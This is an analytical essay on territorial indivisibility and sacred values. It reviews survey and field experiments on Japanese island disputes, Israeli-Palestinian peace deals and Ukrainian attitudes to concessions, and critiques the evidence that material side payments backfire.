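If leaders can make a stake indivisible by what they say about it, describing a territory differently should change what the public will accept. *Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution* (Fang, Li, Tago and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 2,621 Japanese adults surveyed in September 2016. Each respondent read about an island dispute. The researchers varied at random whether the island had historically belonged to Japan, to the neighbouring country or to no one. They also varied the neighbour's military strength and whether the island had known economic value. Respondents then judged several possible outcomes. The study's online appendix gives the percentage who found each outcome acceptable, counting unsure respondents as not accepting it.

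| Outcome | Japan owned it | Neighbour owned it | No one owned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries share sovereignty and use | 20 | 34 | 35 |
| Japan has sovereignty, both use the island | 37 | 36 | 38 |
| Japan has everything and pays compensation, with international monitoring | 39 | 45 | 45 |
| The same without monitoring | 42 | 44 | 40 |
| Japan has everything and pays nothing | 58 | 43 | 47 |

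A few words about history raised support for the undivided outcome by 11 to 15 percentage points and cut support for shared sovereignty by about as much. They barely changed support for letting the neighbour use an island that Japan owned. Respondents cared more about owning the island than about its benefits. Monitoring the compensation deal also made little difference, which suggests that fear of cheating was not the reason people disliked it, although monitors are much weaker than an enforcer. The article reports that the neighbour's strength had no effect on these preferences, but its appendix puts support for the undivided outcome at 53 per cent against a strong neighbour and 46 per cent against a weak one.

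Of the 2,389 respondents with an opinion, 381, or 16 per cent, would accept only full control without compensation. The share was significantly higher when the island had belonged to Japan. Fang and colleagues report that 77 per cent of this uncompromising group supported limited military action, compared with 38 per cent of the other respondents, and 57 per cent supported full military action, compared with 18 per cent. Far fewer of the uncompromising group supported negotiation than the 89 per cent of other respondents who did.

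The gaps on military action are larger than the study's own regression allows. The coefficient for limited military action is 0.746, which in a logistic regression can move a predicted probability by at most about 18 points, all else equal. Starting from 38 per cent, it implies 56 per cent rather than 77. The direction of the result seems sound, but its size is doubtful. The study also did not assign the belief at random, so hawkish people may simply hold both views.

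Other experiments show that the wording matters. In *Framing consensus*, Zellman presented diverse groups of Israelis with arguments about homeland, security, prosperity and settlement, and measured their support for keeping East Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and the West Bank. Only particular arguments produced a consensus behind each claim, and some made people more conciliatory. If attachment alone made these places indivisible, the choice of argument should have mattered much less. *The Power of History* describes an experiment with 1,890 city dwellers in China. An account of the country's humiliations under the late Qing dynasty made respondents more suspicious of foreign governments and more hawkish. However, the experiment measured general attitudes, not views on whether a particular territory could be divided.

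### Tactic or conviction

Leaders also have a reason to call a stake indivisible even when they do not believe it is. Suppose A's leader publicly vows to accept nothing less than the whole, so that he will suffer a domestic political penalty of 0.15 if he compromises. He now needs a share of at least 0.63 to do as well as in war. B will still concede up to 0.68, so the vow rules out the settlements that were worst for A. But if B's leader makes the same vow and faces the same penalty, B will concede no more than 0.53, and the bargaining range disappears. The two states can then go to war over a stake that both leaders privately consider divisible.

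A bluff of this kind can therefore end in the trap Goddard describes, so the failure of talks cannot show whether the leaders meant what they said. Their private papers are better evidence. A leader who secretly explores dividing the stake while publicly ruling it out is either using a tactic or trapped by an earlier one. It also helps to see whether a claim persists when it brings no advantage. Bolivia has for generations refused compromises over the access to the Pacific that it lost to Chile in 1879, even though it has no feasible way to recover it. That is hard to explain as a bargaining tactic between states, but it may still benefit politicians at home.

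Fang and colleagues make a similar argument about the islands that Japan disputes with China and South Korea. Japan denies that any dispute exists over the Senkaku Islands, and South Korea denies one over Takeshima, which Koreans call Dokdo. The claims have lasted for decades without negotiations. But each of these governments controls the islands it refuses to discuss. Denying the dispute protects what it already has, so it could have tactical reasons for the denial even if it considered the islands divisible.

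Members of the public can also overstate their convictions. Official surveys in Japan report high levels of concern about the country's territorial disputes, but Eto's *Beneath the Surface* found substantial private indifference in a list experiment with 4,500 citizens. In a list experiment, respondents say how many statements on a list apply to them but not which ones. Some receive a list with the sensitive statement added, and researchers use the difference between the groups' averages to estimate how common that view is. A small committed minority could still punish a leader who compromised, but Zhou (2024), in *The Causes and Consequences of Territorial Nationalism*, considers it unclear how far public beliefs constrain leaders in these disputes.

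People with firm convictions can still be tactical about how they act on them. In the Japanese survey, 87 per cent of the uncompromising group supported taking the dispute to an international body. *Historical Ownership and Territorial Disputes* (Fang and Li 2019) reports a similar survey in China, where only 38 per cent of the corresponding group did. Japan does not control the territory in two of its three disputes and could gain from a ruling, whereas China holds some of the islands it claims and could lose them. Among Japanese respondents who had a real dispute in mind, the uncompromising were clearly more supportive of limited military action than others only when they were thinking of South Korea, which they may have seen as the weakest of the three opponents. That comparison is based on about a hundred people.

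### Undoing an indivisible claim

If political claims can make a stake indivisible, different claims may make it divisible again. The 1998 agreement in Northern Ireland kept the province in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wished, and let its people be British, Irish or both. In Goddard's terms, it gave each side a justification that the other could recognize, which the slogans of 1886 and 1912 had not. But the agreement came after some thirty years of violence, so it does not show that better wording would have been enough earlier.

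Governments can also avoid claiming that a stake is indivisible. China and Russia both claimed Bolshoy Ussuriysky, a river island on their border, and agreed in 2004 to split it. *China's Historical Statecraft* compares this island with Taiwan and the South China Sea, and traces how Chinese leaders use a story of past glory and humiliation to present lost territory as indivisible. They could have used the island's history of loss in the same way. The settlement is evidence that the Chinese government had a choice, although it had not spent decades telling its citizens that the island could never be divided.

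A government that fears setting a precedent needs a rule that distinguishes one claimant from the next. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, other states recognized its fifteen union republics but not the smaller republics inside them, such as Chechnya. This rule made it easier to let the fifteen go without accepting every later claim to independence.

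## Sacred values and how they differ from strong preferences

A government that would rather lose a shrine in war than sign it away objects to trading it at all, whatever is offered in return. Psychologists have studied individuals who likewise refuse to trade a sacred value for any material benefit. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) added a social element by defining a sacred value as one that a moral community places so far above ordinary goods that merely comparing it with money is an offence.

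People with a strong preference would give up what they value for a large enough offer, even if nobody ever makes one. Suppose two farmers each turn down a million dollars for the family farm. One would sell for ten million, while the other would refuse any sum and resent the haggling. An observer who sees only the first offer cannot tell them apart.

The second farmer follows a rule against selling the farm, which is different from placing an infinite value on it. If he valued it infinitely, he would have to spend everything he owned to reduce the slightest risk to it, and if his children's lives were also infinitely valuable, he would have no way to choose between them and the farm. A rule against selling avoids both problems, and he can follow it faithfully while still putting off repairs to the barn roof. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that the idea of infinite utility is even coherent.

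A bluffer may use the same words as the second farmer, but he has a price in mind and hopes to raise the offer. A sacred value also doesn't have to be religious. Tetlock and colleagues counted racial equality and libertarians' commitment to individual autonomy as examples, and Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), in *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, mention salt, which Gandhi made sacred in his campaign against British rule. Their survey of 334 Americans found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between how often people prayed or attended services and how many of their opinions they refused to sell. The correlation was about the same for opinions that had nothing to do with religion.

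### Rules about taking part

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) used the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs, and traced them to rules about actions. On this account, people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. Someone with a protected value for forests will say she should not buy shares in a logging company, even if her purchase would not change the share price or anyone else's behaviour.

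One of their experiments asked people how much they would pay to save endangered species and varied the probability that the effort would succeed. Someone who cares only about results should offer much less for a small chance than for a large one. Participants with a protected value for endangered species adjusted their offers less than the others did, but they still adjusted them somewhat, so even they were not following an absolute rule.

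Tetlock and colleagues studied how people judge others who consider such a trade. They distinguished a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against money, from a tragic trade-off, which sets one sacred value against another. Routine trade-offs, such as paying someone to clean a house, involve no sacred value. In their hospital experiment, 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about an administrator. In the taboo versions, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only liver. The versions also differed in what he chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants' average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

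| Robert's choice | After long thought | Quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo: spends the money on the hospital | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Taboo: saves Johnny | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| Tragic: saves the other boy | 3.33 | 4.31 |
| Tragic: saves Johnny | 3.05 | 4.43 |

People thought Robert wiser if he deliberated for a long time over which of two children to save. When he was choosing between saving a child and saving money, they judged him more harshly for deliberating, even if he saved the child. But the million dollars could buy equipment and pay doctors, which would presumably save other patients, so the taboo choice could be described as a tragic one. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reported that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone rewords it as tragic or routine.

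Communities also differ in which trades they find offensive. Tetlock and colleagues asked politically active students about buying and selling votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians were hardly annoyed. The analysis included only twelve libertarians, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a negotiator cannot assume that an offer he finds routine will seem routine to the other side.

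### Asking about unlimited benefits

Researchers usually identify a sacred value by asking whether a person would accept a trade if the benefits were great enough. Sheikh and colleagues asked Palestinian adolescents this about sovereignty over East Jerusalem, the return of refugees and recognition of a Jewish right to Israel. They classed an issue as sacred for anyone who rejected compromise "no matter how great the benefits" to the Palestinian people. In the field experiments on territorial disputes, a respondent who gives this answer counts as a moral absolutist. This test is stricter than the one in the Japanese island survey, where the uncompromising respondents had rejected a handful of particular deals.

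In a second method, researchers ask people to choose between two opposing statements and then ask whether any sum of money would make them switch. Sheikh and colleagues gave each of their American respondents 31 such pairs, including one about being a Mac or a PC person, and the average respondent refused to switch on 22. Few people can have 22 commitments comparable to a believer's attachment to a shrine, so the method probably also picks up a dislike of being bought. Still, in earlier work that Sheikh and colleagues cite, such refusals strongly predicted whether people would auction off their position for real money.

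A refusal can also mean that the respondent has not thought of a large enough benefit, or does not believe that anyone would deliver it. Its meaning also depends on how the question is worded. Rozin and Wolf (2008), in *Attachment to land*, surveyed 184 students in Israel and 134 Jewish students in the United States. In one question, 65 per cent of the Israelis and 53 per cent of the Americans refused to swap a piece of land on Israel's border for a similar piece just across it. But the swap offered them no gain, so refusing it is weak evidence of sacredness. Their question about Har Hertzel, a cemetery in Jerusalem where major figures in Israel's history are buried, gave better evidence. 83 per cent of the Israelis and 70 per cent of the Americans said they would never trade that land "for other land or anything else".

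A yes-or-no answer also does not show what a person would do to defend the value, since someone who would only complain about a treaty can give the same answer as someone who would take up arms against it.

### The pseudo-sacred objection

Some researchers suspect that many of these commitments are only pseudo-sacred, meaning that people hold them sincerely until doing so requires a large sacrifice. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most of the research has involved low stakes. As the stakes rise, people have to defer less to sacred values, because nobody has unlimited resources for every cause. For example, an official who sets a road-safety budget implicitly puts a price on a life.

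Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, tested how firmly people hold such values. They first asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as felling an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57 per cent of cases, the students called the action unacceptable whatever the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify it. They could do so in about half of these cases, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

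In a later experiment with 63 people, participants had to find counterexamples for half of the items. Among these participants, the share of protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the rest. Finding counterexamples therefore reduced refusals, but most remained.

The counterexamples themselves weaken the objection. Participants in this experiment found an exception to 33 of the 51 refusals that Baron and Leshner challenged, and dropped 17 of the refusals. But 20 of the 33 exceptions exchanged like for like, such as one species for another. Those are tragic trade-offs, and a person who would give up one holy place to save another has not agreed to sell either. The questionnaire may have prompted such answers, since it had already asked about similar exchanges. In another of the experiments, participants played a president who had to cut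 one of two programmes. In about two thirds of the cases where they had refused to cut either, they saw nothing immoral in sacrificing one for the other.

Baron and Leshner's results on risk are harder to reconcile with an absolute rule. They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, and the possible harms included the extinction of a wild plant. Some participants said they would not accept a given harm at any level of risk. Yet they approved the wheat in 43 per cent of such cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, and in 8 per cent when the chance of harm was one in ten. In cases without a protected value, the figures were 86 and 34 per cent.

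Baron and Leshner called protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", though they allowed that people may simply treat very small probabilities as zero. The result offers little support for settling a dispute over a shrine by drawing lots, because B in the running example would lose the draw with probability 0.6, far above the risks that these participants were willing to accept. The result is more relevant to agreements that leave a holy place in its owners' hands but expose it to a small risk.

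The evidence on rewording is also mixed. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values gave much the same answers to environmental problems whether the description stressed gains or losses, while people with few such values were easily swayed. This result does not contradict Tetlock's, because turning a taboo trade-off into a tragic one is a bigger change that alters what people think they are giving the value up for.

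*Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) argues that psychologists rely far too heavily on laboratory studies of undergraduates. A student who changes her mind about a dam in a questionnaire gives up nothing central to her life. Between 2004 and 2009, the team surveyed nearly 5,000 Israelis and Palestinians, including settlers, refugees, Hamas supporters and political leaders, about compromises that negotiators might realistically propose. Nearly half of the settlers said they would not consider trading any West Bank land for peace, and adding money to a deal hardened opposition among respondents who rejected such trades outright.

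The complaint about samples is fair, since students made up at least half of the participants in nearly all of Baron and Leshner's experiments, and few of them probably had much at stake in the fate of a tuna fishery. But the field surveys also used hypothetical deals, and a settler who rejects one in an interview does not have to endure continued conflict as a result. The interviewers also did not press people for counterexamples, so the surveys cannot show that settlers would keep refusing if challenged in the ways that changed some students' minds.

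### Symbolic attachment to the West Bank

People may also refuse to give up land because they need it. An Israeli who fears rocket fire from the West Bank hills and one who believes that God promised them to the Jews may both refuse to give them up, but a reliable guarantee of security should move only the first. In *Contested Ground*, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) used survey experiments in Israel to separate material attachment to the land from symbolic attachment. They found that a "substantial segment" of the Jewish population valued the West Bank for intangible reasons, including voters of moderate-right and centrist parties as well as the far right. They concluded that such attachment leaves Israeli leaders considerably less room to bargain, whichever parties form the government.

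Their finding makes it harder to dismiss attachment to the West Bank as a fringe belief or a cover for security concerns. But symbolic attachment includes more than sacred values. A voter can love Hebron for its biblical past and still accept losing it in exchange for a lasting peace. In Zellman's experiments, some arguments made Israelis more conciliatory, which suggests that at least part of this attachment is flexible.

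### From persons to states

A value held by part of the public matters to a negotiation only if it affects what a government will sign. This happens most directly when the leader shares the value, as Menachem Begin did. He returned all of Sinai to Egypt for peace but would not give up the West Bank. Leaders can sometimes find an exception within their own rules. After the attacks of September 2001, the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, asked a council of clerics to confirm that he could not surrender Osama bin Laden, because bin Laden was a guest. According to Ginges and colleagues, the clerics replied that a guest should not cause his host problems and that bin Laden should leave. Ginges and colleagues think the United States should have kept up the pressure for a solution of this kind instead of ridiculing the council and bombing. That may be too hopeful, since the clerics said only that bin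 Laden should leave, not that the Taliban should hand him over.

A leader who does not share the value may still answer to voters who do. If a treaty needs a majority in a referendum and 30 per cent of voters reject it on principle, about 71 per cent of the rest must vote for it. If only 16 per cent reject it on principle, it needs about 60 per cent of the rest.

Even when some voters refuse absolutely, however, the political penalty their leader faces for signing is finite. In the running example, A could keep the whole stake and pay B up to 0.52, while B expects 0.32 from war. If the penalty for B's leader is equivalent to 0.15, he needs a payment of at least 0.47, and a deal remains possible. If it is equivalent to 0.25, he needs 0.57, which is more than A will pay. The penalty prevents an agreement only when it exceeds 0.2, the amount the two states save by not fighting. This assumes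 that the penalty does not grow with the payment, which is doubtful if voters see the payment as a bribe.

The hospital experiment suggests that leaders may face a backlash just for considering a deal. Participants thought less of Robert for hesitating, even when he saved the child, and those who had read about a taboo trade-off were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. If voters judge governments in the same way, open talks about a sacred stake could mobilize opponents before any agreement exists. Leaders would then have good reason to explore such deals in secret, as Lord Carnarvon did over Ireland.

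If a government depends on a small group, that group can block a deal that most voters would accept. In Israel's parliament of 120 seats, a coalition with 64 loses its majority when a party with five leaves. The prime minister can look for a replacement among centrist parties, but this is harder if centrist voters feel the same attachment, as Manekin and colleagues found. A group with no seats may turn to violence, as an Israeli opponent of the Oslo agreements did when he murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995.

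Without such a hold over the government, even a determined group can lose. In 2004 the members of Ariel Sharon's own party voted against his plan to leave Gaza. He won parliament's approval with opposition votes, and the following year the army removed the settlers.

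## Field experiments on offering money or peace for sacred stakes

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) found that Israelis and Palestinians who refused to trade a stake for any benefit opposed a deal more strongly when the researchers added money to it, or even a promise of peace. This "backfire effect" is an exception to bargaining theory, in which a side payment may be too small to win someone over but gives them no reason to dislike the deal more.

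### Six hypothetical peace deals

The team surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in the survey. Among the settlers, 46 per cent were moral absolutists, who said that Jews could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Over 80 per cent of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return, their claim to go back to former homes inside Israel, and 54 per cent of the students were absolutists about both the right of return and Jerusalem.

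The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of a peace deal. In the first version of one deal shown to settlers, "Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria", the biblical name for the West Bank. Israel would absorb no refugees, and a Palestinian state would exist beside it. The second version added that "the United States would give Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years". The third left out the money and had the Palestinians give up their right of return. Each survey contained two such experiments.

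| Respondents | Their side's concession | Added benefit | Adversary's symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States | Palestinians give up the right of return |
| Settlers | Recognize the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognize the Jewish right to the biblical Land of Israel |
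| Students | Recognize the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | $1 billion a year for 10 years from Israel | Israel recognizes the Palestinian right to a state and apologizes |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | $1,000 a year per family for 10 years from Israel | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | $1 billion a year for 100 years from the United States and the European Union | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
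| Refugees | Recognize the Jewish right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognizes the right of return |

The added benefit softened opposition among settlers and students who were not absolutists, as bargaining theory predicts. Absolutist settlers and students reported more anger and disgust when the deal included the benefit, and more support for violent opposition to the deal. Absolutist refugees reacted the same way, but that survey had fewer than 40 non-absolutists for each version of a deal, too few for a good comparison.

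Symbolic concessions cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. Respondents did not become more confident that the deal would work, so reassurance about the other side's intentions does not seem to explain the change. Such concessions are difficult for the side that makes them. Israeli recognition of the right of return softened the reactions of absolutist refugees, but it was also the sacrifice that one of the deals required of settlers.

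### The size of the effect

The article's main text charts the backfire effect and gives test results but no effect size, though the size can be estimated roughly from the tests. For support for violence, every p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the benefit had no effect) was 0.0065 or lower, and each version of a settler deal had about 90 absolutist respondents. If the test compared absolutists who saw the benefit with absolutists who did not, these figures imply a difference of at least a third of a standard deviation. If it compared the absolutists' reaction to the benefit with everyone else's, the two reactions differed by at least half a standard deviation.

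Either would be a small to moderate effect. A shift of a third of a standard deviation would make an absolutist of average anger angrier than about 63 per cent of the absolutists who saw the plain deal.

Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The main result's p-value of 0.0065 would double to 0.013 in a two-tailed test, which is still good evidence. The choice of test matters more for one result on symbolic concessions, the fall in settlers' average support for violence, where the one-tailed p-value was already about 0.06.

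Each deal in the experiments came with a single benefit of fixed size, so the results do not show that a bigger offer provokes more anger than a smaller one. Ginges and colleagues nevertheless wrote in their 2011 review of this research that disgust grew with the size of the incentive.

A separate survey of Palestinians in 2005 did vary the amount, asking whether the family of a suicide bomber should receive compensation of 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Respondents found the larger sums less acceptable. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod 2008) describes follow-up interviews in which people would accept a minimal payment for a lost wage earner or a demolished house, but thought a large one made the bomber look like someone who had died for money. The larger sums may also simply have seemed greedy, since the family was asking for the money and society would have to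 pay it. Respondents who thought suicide attacks unacceptable, and so had no martyr's honour to protect, also found the larger sums less acceptable.

Atran and Axelrod also describe an experiment in which the larger benefit was saving lives. Palestinians who regarded compromise as a violation of sacred values were more willing to delay a suicide bombing for the sake of a sick father than to save a whole family, including the father. But the two versions differed in more than the number of lives, because caring for a sick father is a duty, while Atran and Axelrod suggest that respondents saw saving one's family from Israeli retaliation as cowardice.

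### Bribes, threats and distrust

Because the 2007 experiments used random assignment, they are good evidence that the added benefit made absolutists angrier. They are weaker evidence that sacredness was the reason, because the researchers measured absolutism and could not assign it. For example, absolutists may also trust foreign governments less, and a suspicious person may see a generous offer as a trap.

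A stingy offer can offend people too, but that probably doesn't fully explain why absolutists reacted badly. A billion dollars a year came to only about $140 for each Israeli, not much for the West Bank, yet the same offer softened the other settlers. Absolutist students also reacted badly to $1,000 a year per family, a substantial sum for most Palestinians.

The deals that added peace raise a harder problem for bargaining theory. If a promise of peace makes people angrier, the gains from settling become a reason to refuse. But people may have been reacting to the wording. The deal offered refugees a life free of "the fear of Israeli violence and aggression", which they could take as a threat that the violence would go on until Palestinians gave in. Settlers could likewise take an offer of freedom from terrorism as blackmail. Since people also resist threats over things that are not sacred,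 the anger may not be specific to sacred stakes.

All the deals were hypothetical, and the experiments measured attitudes. They show that some opponents became more hostile, but not that anyone who would have accepted a deal turned against it. On violence, the team asked settlers and refugees to predict how far their own community would support it. In another survey, the team asked settlers about their behaviour and found that those who thought violence effective were no more likely to have taken part in it. That result supports the view that principle matters more than calculation, but it relies on settlers' own reports and involved no offer of money.

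Some cases outside surveys involve real money. The United States took the Black Hills from the Lakota Sioux in 1877, and in 1980 its Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation. The tribes, among the poorest communities in the country, have refused the money ever since, and with interest it has grown to over a billion dollars. Sceptics might say that they are holding out for something better. Atran and Axelrod reply that one can explain any refusal this way after the fact, so the explanation predicts nothing. They have a point, but the tribes also have another reason to refuse, since taking the money would weaken their claim to the land. The refusal is strong evidence of a sacred value, but it does not show that a larger sum made anyone angrier.

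In 2008 Atran and Axelrod also doubted that a $50 million bounty would persuade Pashtun tribesmen to betray Osama bin Laden, because their code of honour requires them to protect a guest. Later events weakened this example. American forces found him three years later in Abbottabad, a garrison town away from the Afghan frontier, so the tribesmen may have had no information to sell. People also sometimes break codes of hospitality. In 2003 an Iraqi who had sheltered Saddam Hussein's two sons reportedly gave them up for $30 million.

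### Interviews with leaders

In February and March 2007 the researchers put similar questions to political leaders. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007) report in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* that they asked 14 interviewees in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories to verify their statements for publication. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected peace without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that.

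Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was asked whether he would seriously consider a Palestinian state on the 1967 borders if every major Palestinian faction, including Hamas, recognized the Jewish people's right to a state. He said yes, if the Palestinians proved their sincerity and changed their textbooks. He also wanted the border moved far enough to put Ben Gurion Airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

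In the surveys of the public, a symbolic concession by itself softened absolutists. Leaders saw it only as a condition for opening serious talks about land, property and security, as one would expect of people who would have to carry out an agreement and answer for it.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the experiments. Each person heard all the offers in turn, and a Hamas leader speaking for publication could hardly say that his movement would compromise for money. Atran and colleagues note that nothing the leaders said off the record contradicted their public answers. Netanyahu's conditional yes is weak evidence of what he would have done, since Hamas never offered the recognition he required and he later rejected a Palestinian state altogether.

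There is some historical support for making the symbolic concession first. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it refused to discuss compensation for the property of murdered Jews until West Germany publicly expressed contrition. That September, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave a speech that Atran and Axelrod call half-hearted, since he claimed that most Germans had abhorred the crimes. The speech was enough for talks to begin, and the following year West Germany agreed to pay about three billion marks. Even so, many Israelis regarded the payment as blood money. Menachem Begin led a violent demonstration against it, and parliament approved the negotiations by only 61 to 50.

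The Israeli-Palestinian talks at Taba in January 2001 are a less certain case. The Palestinian delegation formally demanded that Israel accept moral and legal responsibility for the refugees. According to Atran and Axelrod, it played down this demand once Israel was willing to express some responsibility and let a limited number of refugees return. But the return of even a few thousand people is a material concession as well as a symbolic one, and the talks ended without an agreement when Israel's government was about to fall.

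### Tests in other conflicts

The 2011 review lists three more studies in which material incentives backfired. One involved students at Islamic boarding schools in Indonesia. Atran's report to the US Air Force, *Small Group Dynamics in the Evolution of Global Network Terrorism*, includes it among the selected publications, under a title that refers to "noninstrumental reasoning over sacred values". Another involved Iranians who regard their country's nuclear energy programme as sacred. The third, *Group Identity Salience in Sacred Value Based Cultural Conflict*, by Sonya Sachdeva and Douglas Medin, covered two disputes between Hindus and Muslims in India.

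The Indian results were mixed. According to the review, the effect appeared among Muslims over Kashmir and among Hindus over the site of the Babri Mosque in Ayodhya, which many Hindus believe to be the birthplace of the god Ram. Those are two of the four possible combinations of community and dispute. In DNA India's *In a sacred tug of war*, Sachdeva said that Muslims in and around Ayodhya seemed more willing to give up the mosque site for what she called a "taboo plus tragic" trade-off, which presumably combined a material benefit with a sacrifice by the other side. The pattern fits the theory if each dispute is sacred mainly to one community, and Sachdeva described the mosque site as more sacred to Hindus. But a researcher could also come up with that explanation after seeing the results.

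All of these studies come from the same circle of researchers. Medin, for example, co-authored both the original experiments and the Indian study. The review lists no test by an unconnected team, and a preregistered test by such a team would be more useful than a study of another conflict by the same group. *What Sustains Wars*, a recent account of the wider research programme, reasonably says that buying off committed extremists "could well backfire".

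### Refusing to trade in Ukraine

The best recent evidence on whether people in a war will trade land for material relief comes from Ukraine. In July 2022, five months after the full-scale Russian invasion, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians for *At any cost* (2024). They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each package was a strategy for the war that specified how much territory Ukraine would concede, how independent its government would be, how many soldiers and civilians would die, and how likely a Russian nuclear strike was. They concluded that respondents rejected political and territorial concessions regardless of the number of deaths or the risk of a nuclear strike.

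Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original projected harms over three months, and half saw much greater harms over a year, with up to 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of up to 45 per cent. The results were almost the same in both groups. Resistance to concessions had weakened since 2022 but remained strong.

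| Result | 2022 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in support for a strategy that cedes Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk (percentage points) | 20 | 12 |
| Fall in support for a strategy that leaves a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv (percentage points) | 36 | about 31 |
| Choose to avoid a Russian-controlled government when they can | 79% | 76–77% |
| Choose full territorial integrity when Russian control is not an option | 72% | 65% |

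Respondents paid attention to casualties when two strategies led to the same political and territorial outcome. When the outcomes differed, each of the costs changed their choices by less than six points.

The percentages overstate how many people are absolutists. Someone with no opinion about territory would pick the strategy that kept full territorial integrity about half the time by chance. If 30 per cent of respondents always insisted on it and the rest chose on other grounds, 65 per cent of choices would favour it. If some of the rest also preferred, without insisting, to keep the territory, the share who always insisted would be smaller. By the same reasoning, slightly more than half at most would reject a Russian-controlled government every time. These figures assume that people answered consistently, but they are far from showing that the whole nation refuses to trade.

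The experiment tests refusal to trade, not the backfire effect. It offered no money for a concession and did not separate absolutists from other respondents. It comes close to testing for backfire in one respect, because a strategy that cedes land but has few deaths is a concession with a benefit attached. If such benefits backfired on average, respondents should have liked territorial concessions less when they came with fewer deaths. Dill and colleagues instead found that lower casualties were at least as welcome when the strategy gave up land as when it did not. But saving lives is itself a sacred value for most people, so this may be a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, in which case nobody would predict a backfire.

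Other Ukrainian surveys suggest that what people get in return matters to many of them. Euromaidan Press (2026), in *70% of Ukrainians do not believe that peace talks will lead to lasting peace*, describes a Kyiv International Institute of Sociology poll about withdrawing troops from the Donbas, the eastern region of Donetsk and Luhansk, in exchange for American and European security guarantees. Although the deal as described did not require recognizing Russian sovereignty there, 57 per cent rejected it outright and 36 per cent accepted it, mostly with reluctance. Acceptance fell to 25 per cent after the pollsters explained that the United States would not station troops in Ukraine, close its skies to Russian attack or supply free weapons. About a tenth of the public would accept a withdrawal for a strong guarantee but not for a weak one.

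Diplomacy can also change opinion. Alexseev and Dembitskyi (2025) found in *Where Concessions Meet Resolve* that support for a negotiated settlement rose significantly around the summits of August 2025.

People seem to care more about results when they judge negotiation than when they judge force. In an experiment that the 2011 review describes, American students and residents of Lagos read that either an attack or a negotiation would free all of 100 hostages. Participants supported the two options equally at first. When asked how many hostages had to survive for that support to continue, people who had read about negotiation required a majority, while those who had read about an attack required an average of one. Supporters of Hamas gave similar answers. A leader who promotes a peace agreement by its benefits may therefore lose public support quickly if the benefits are late, a risk that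 advocates of force do not face.

### Paying for a stake that some people hold sacred

A payment does not have to backfire completely to wreck a deal. In the running example, B expects 0.32 from war and A will pay up to 0.52, so B's leader can still sign if doing so carries a fixed political penalty of 0.15. Now suppose the payment itself causes anger, and that the political damage from this anger cancels a tenth of whatever he brings home. He then needs a payment x such that

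0.9x − 0.15 ≥ 0.32,

which comes to about 0.522, just more than A will pay. Without the fixed penalty, the deal would survive until the anger cancelled more than about 38 per cent of the payment.

These figures describe the public as a whole, but the 2007 experiments found opposite reactions within the same population. In a referendum, the absolutists would vote no with or without the money, so offering it loses the government none of their votes and may win some from everyone else. But it can make the absolutists angrier, which matters most when a small party can bring down the government or a few violent people can destroy an agreement. Side payments therefore work better for winning a vote than for calming the people most likely to fight the result.

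A government could also aim its payments at the settlers who did not rule out giving up land. They made up more than half of those surveyed, and money reduced their opposition. An early offer to cover moving costs might persuade many of them to leave before any treaty exists, though absolutists would then make up a larger share of the settlers the government still had to move.

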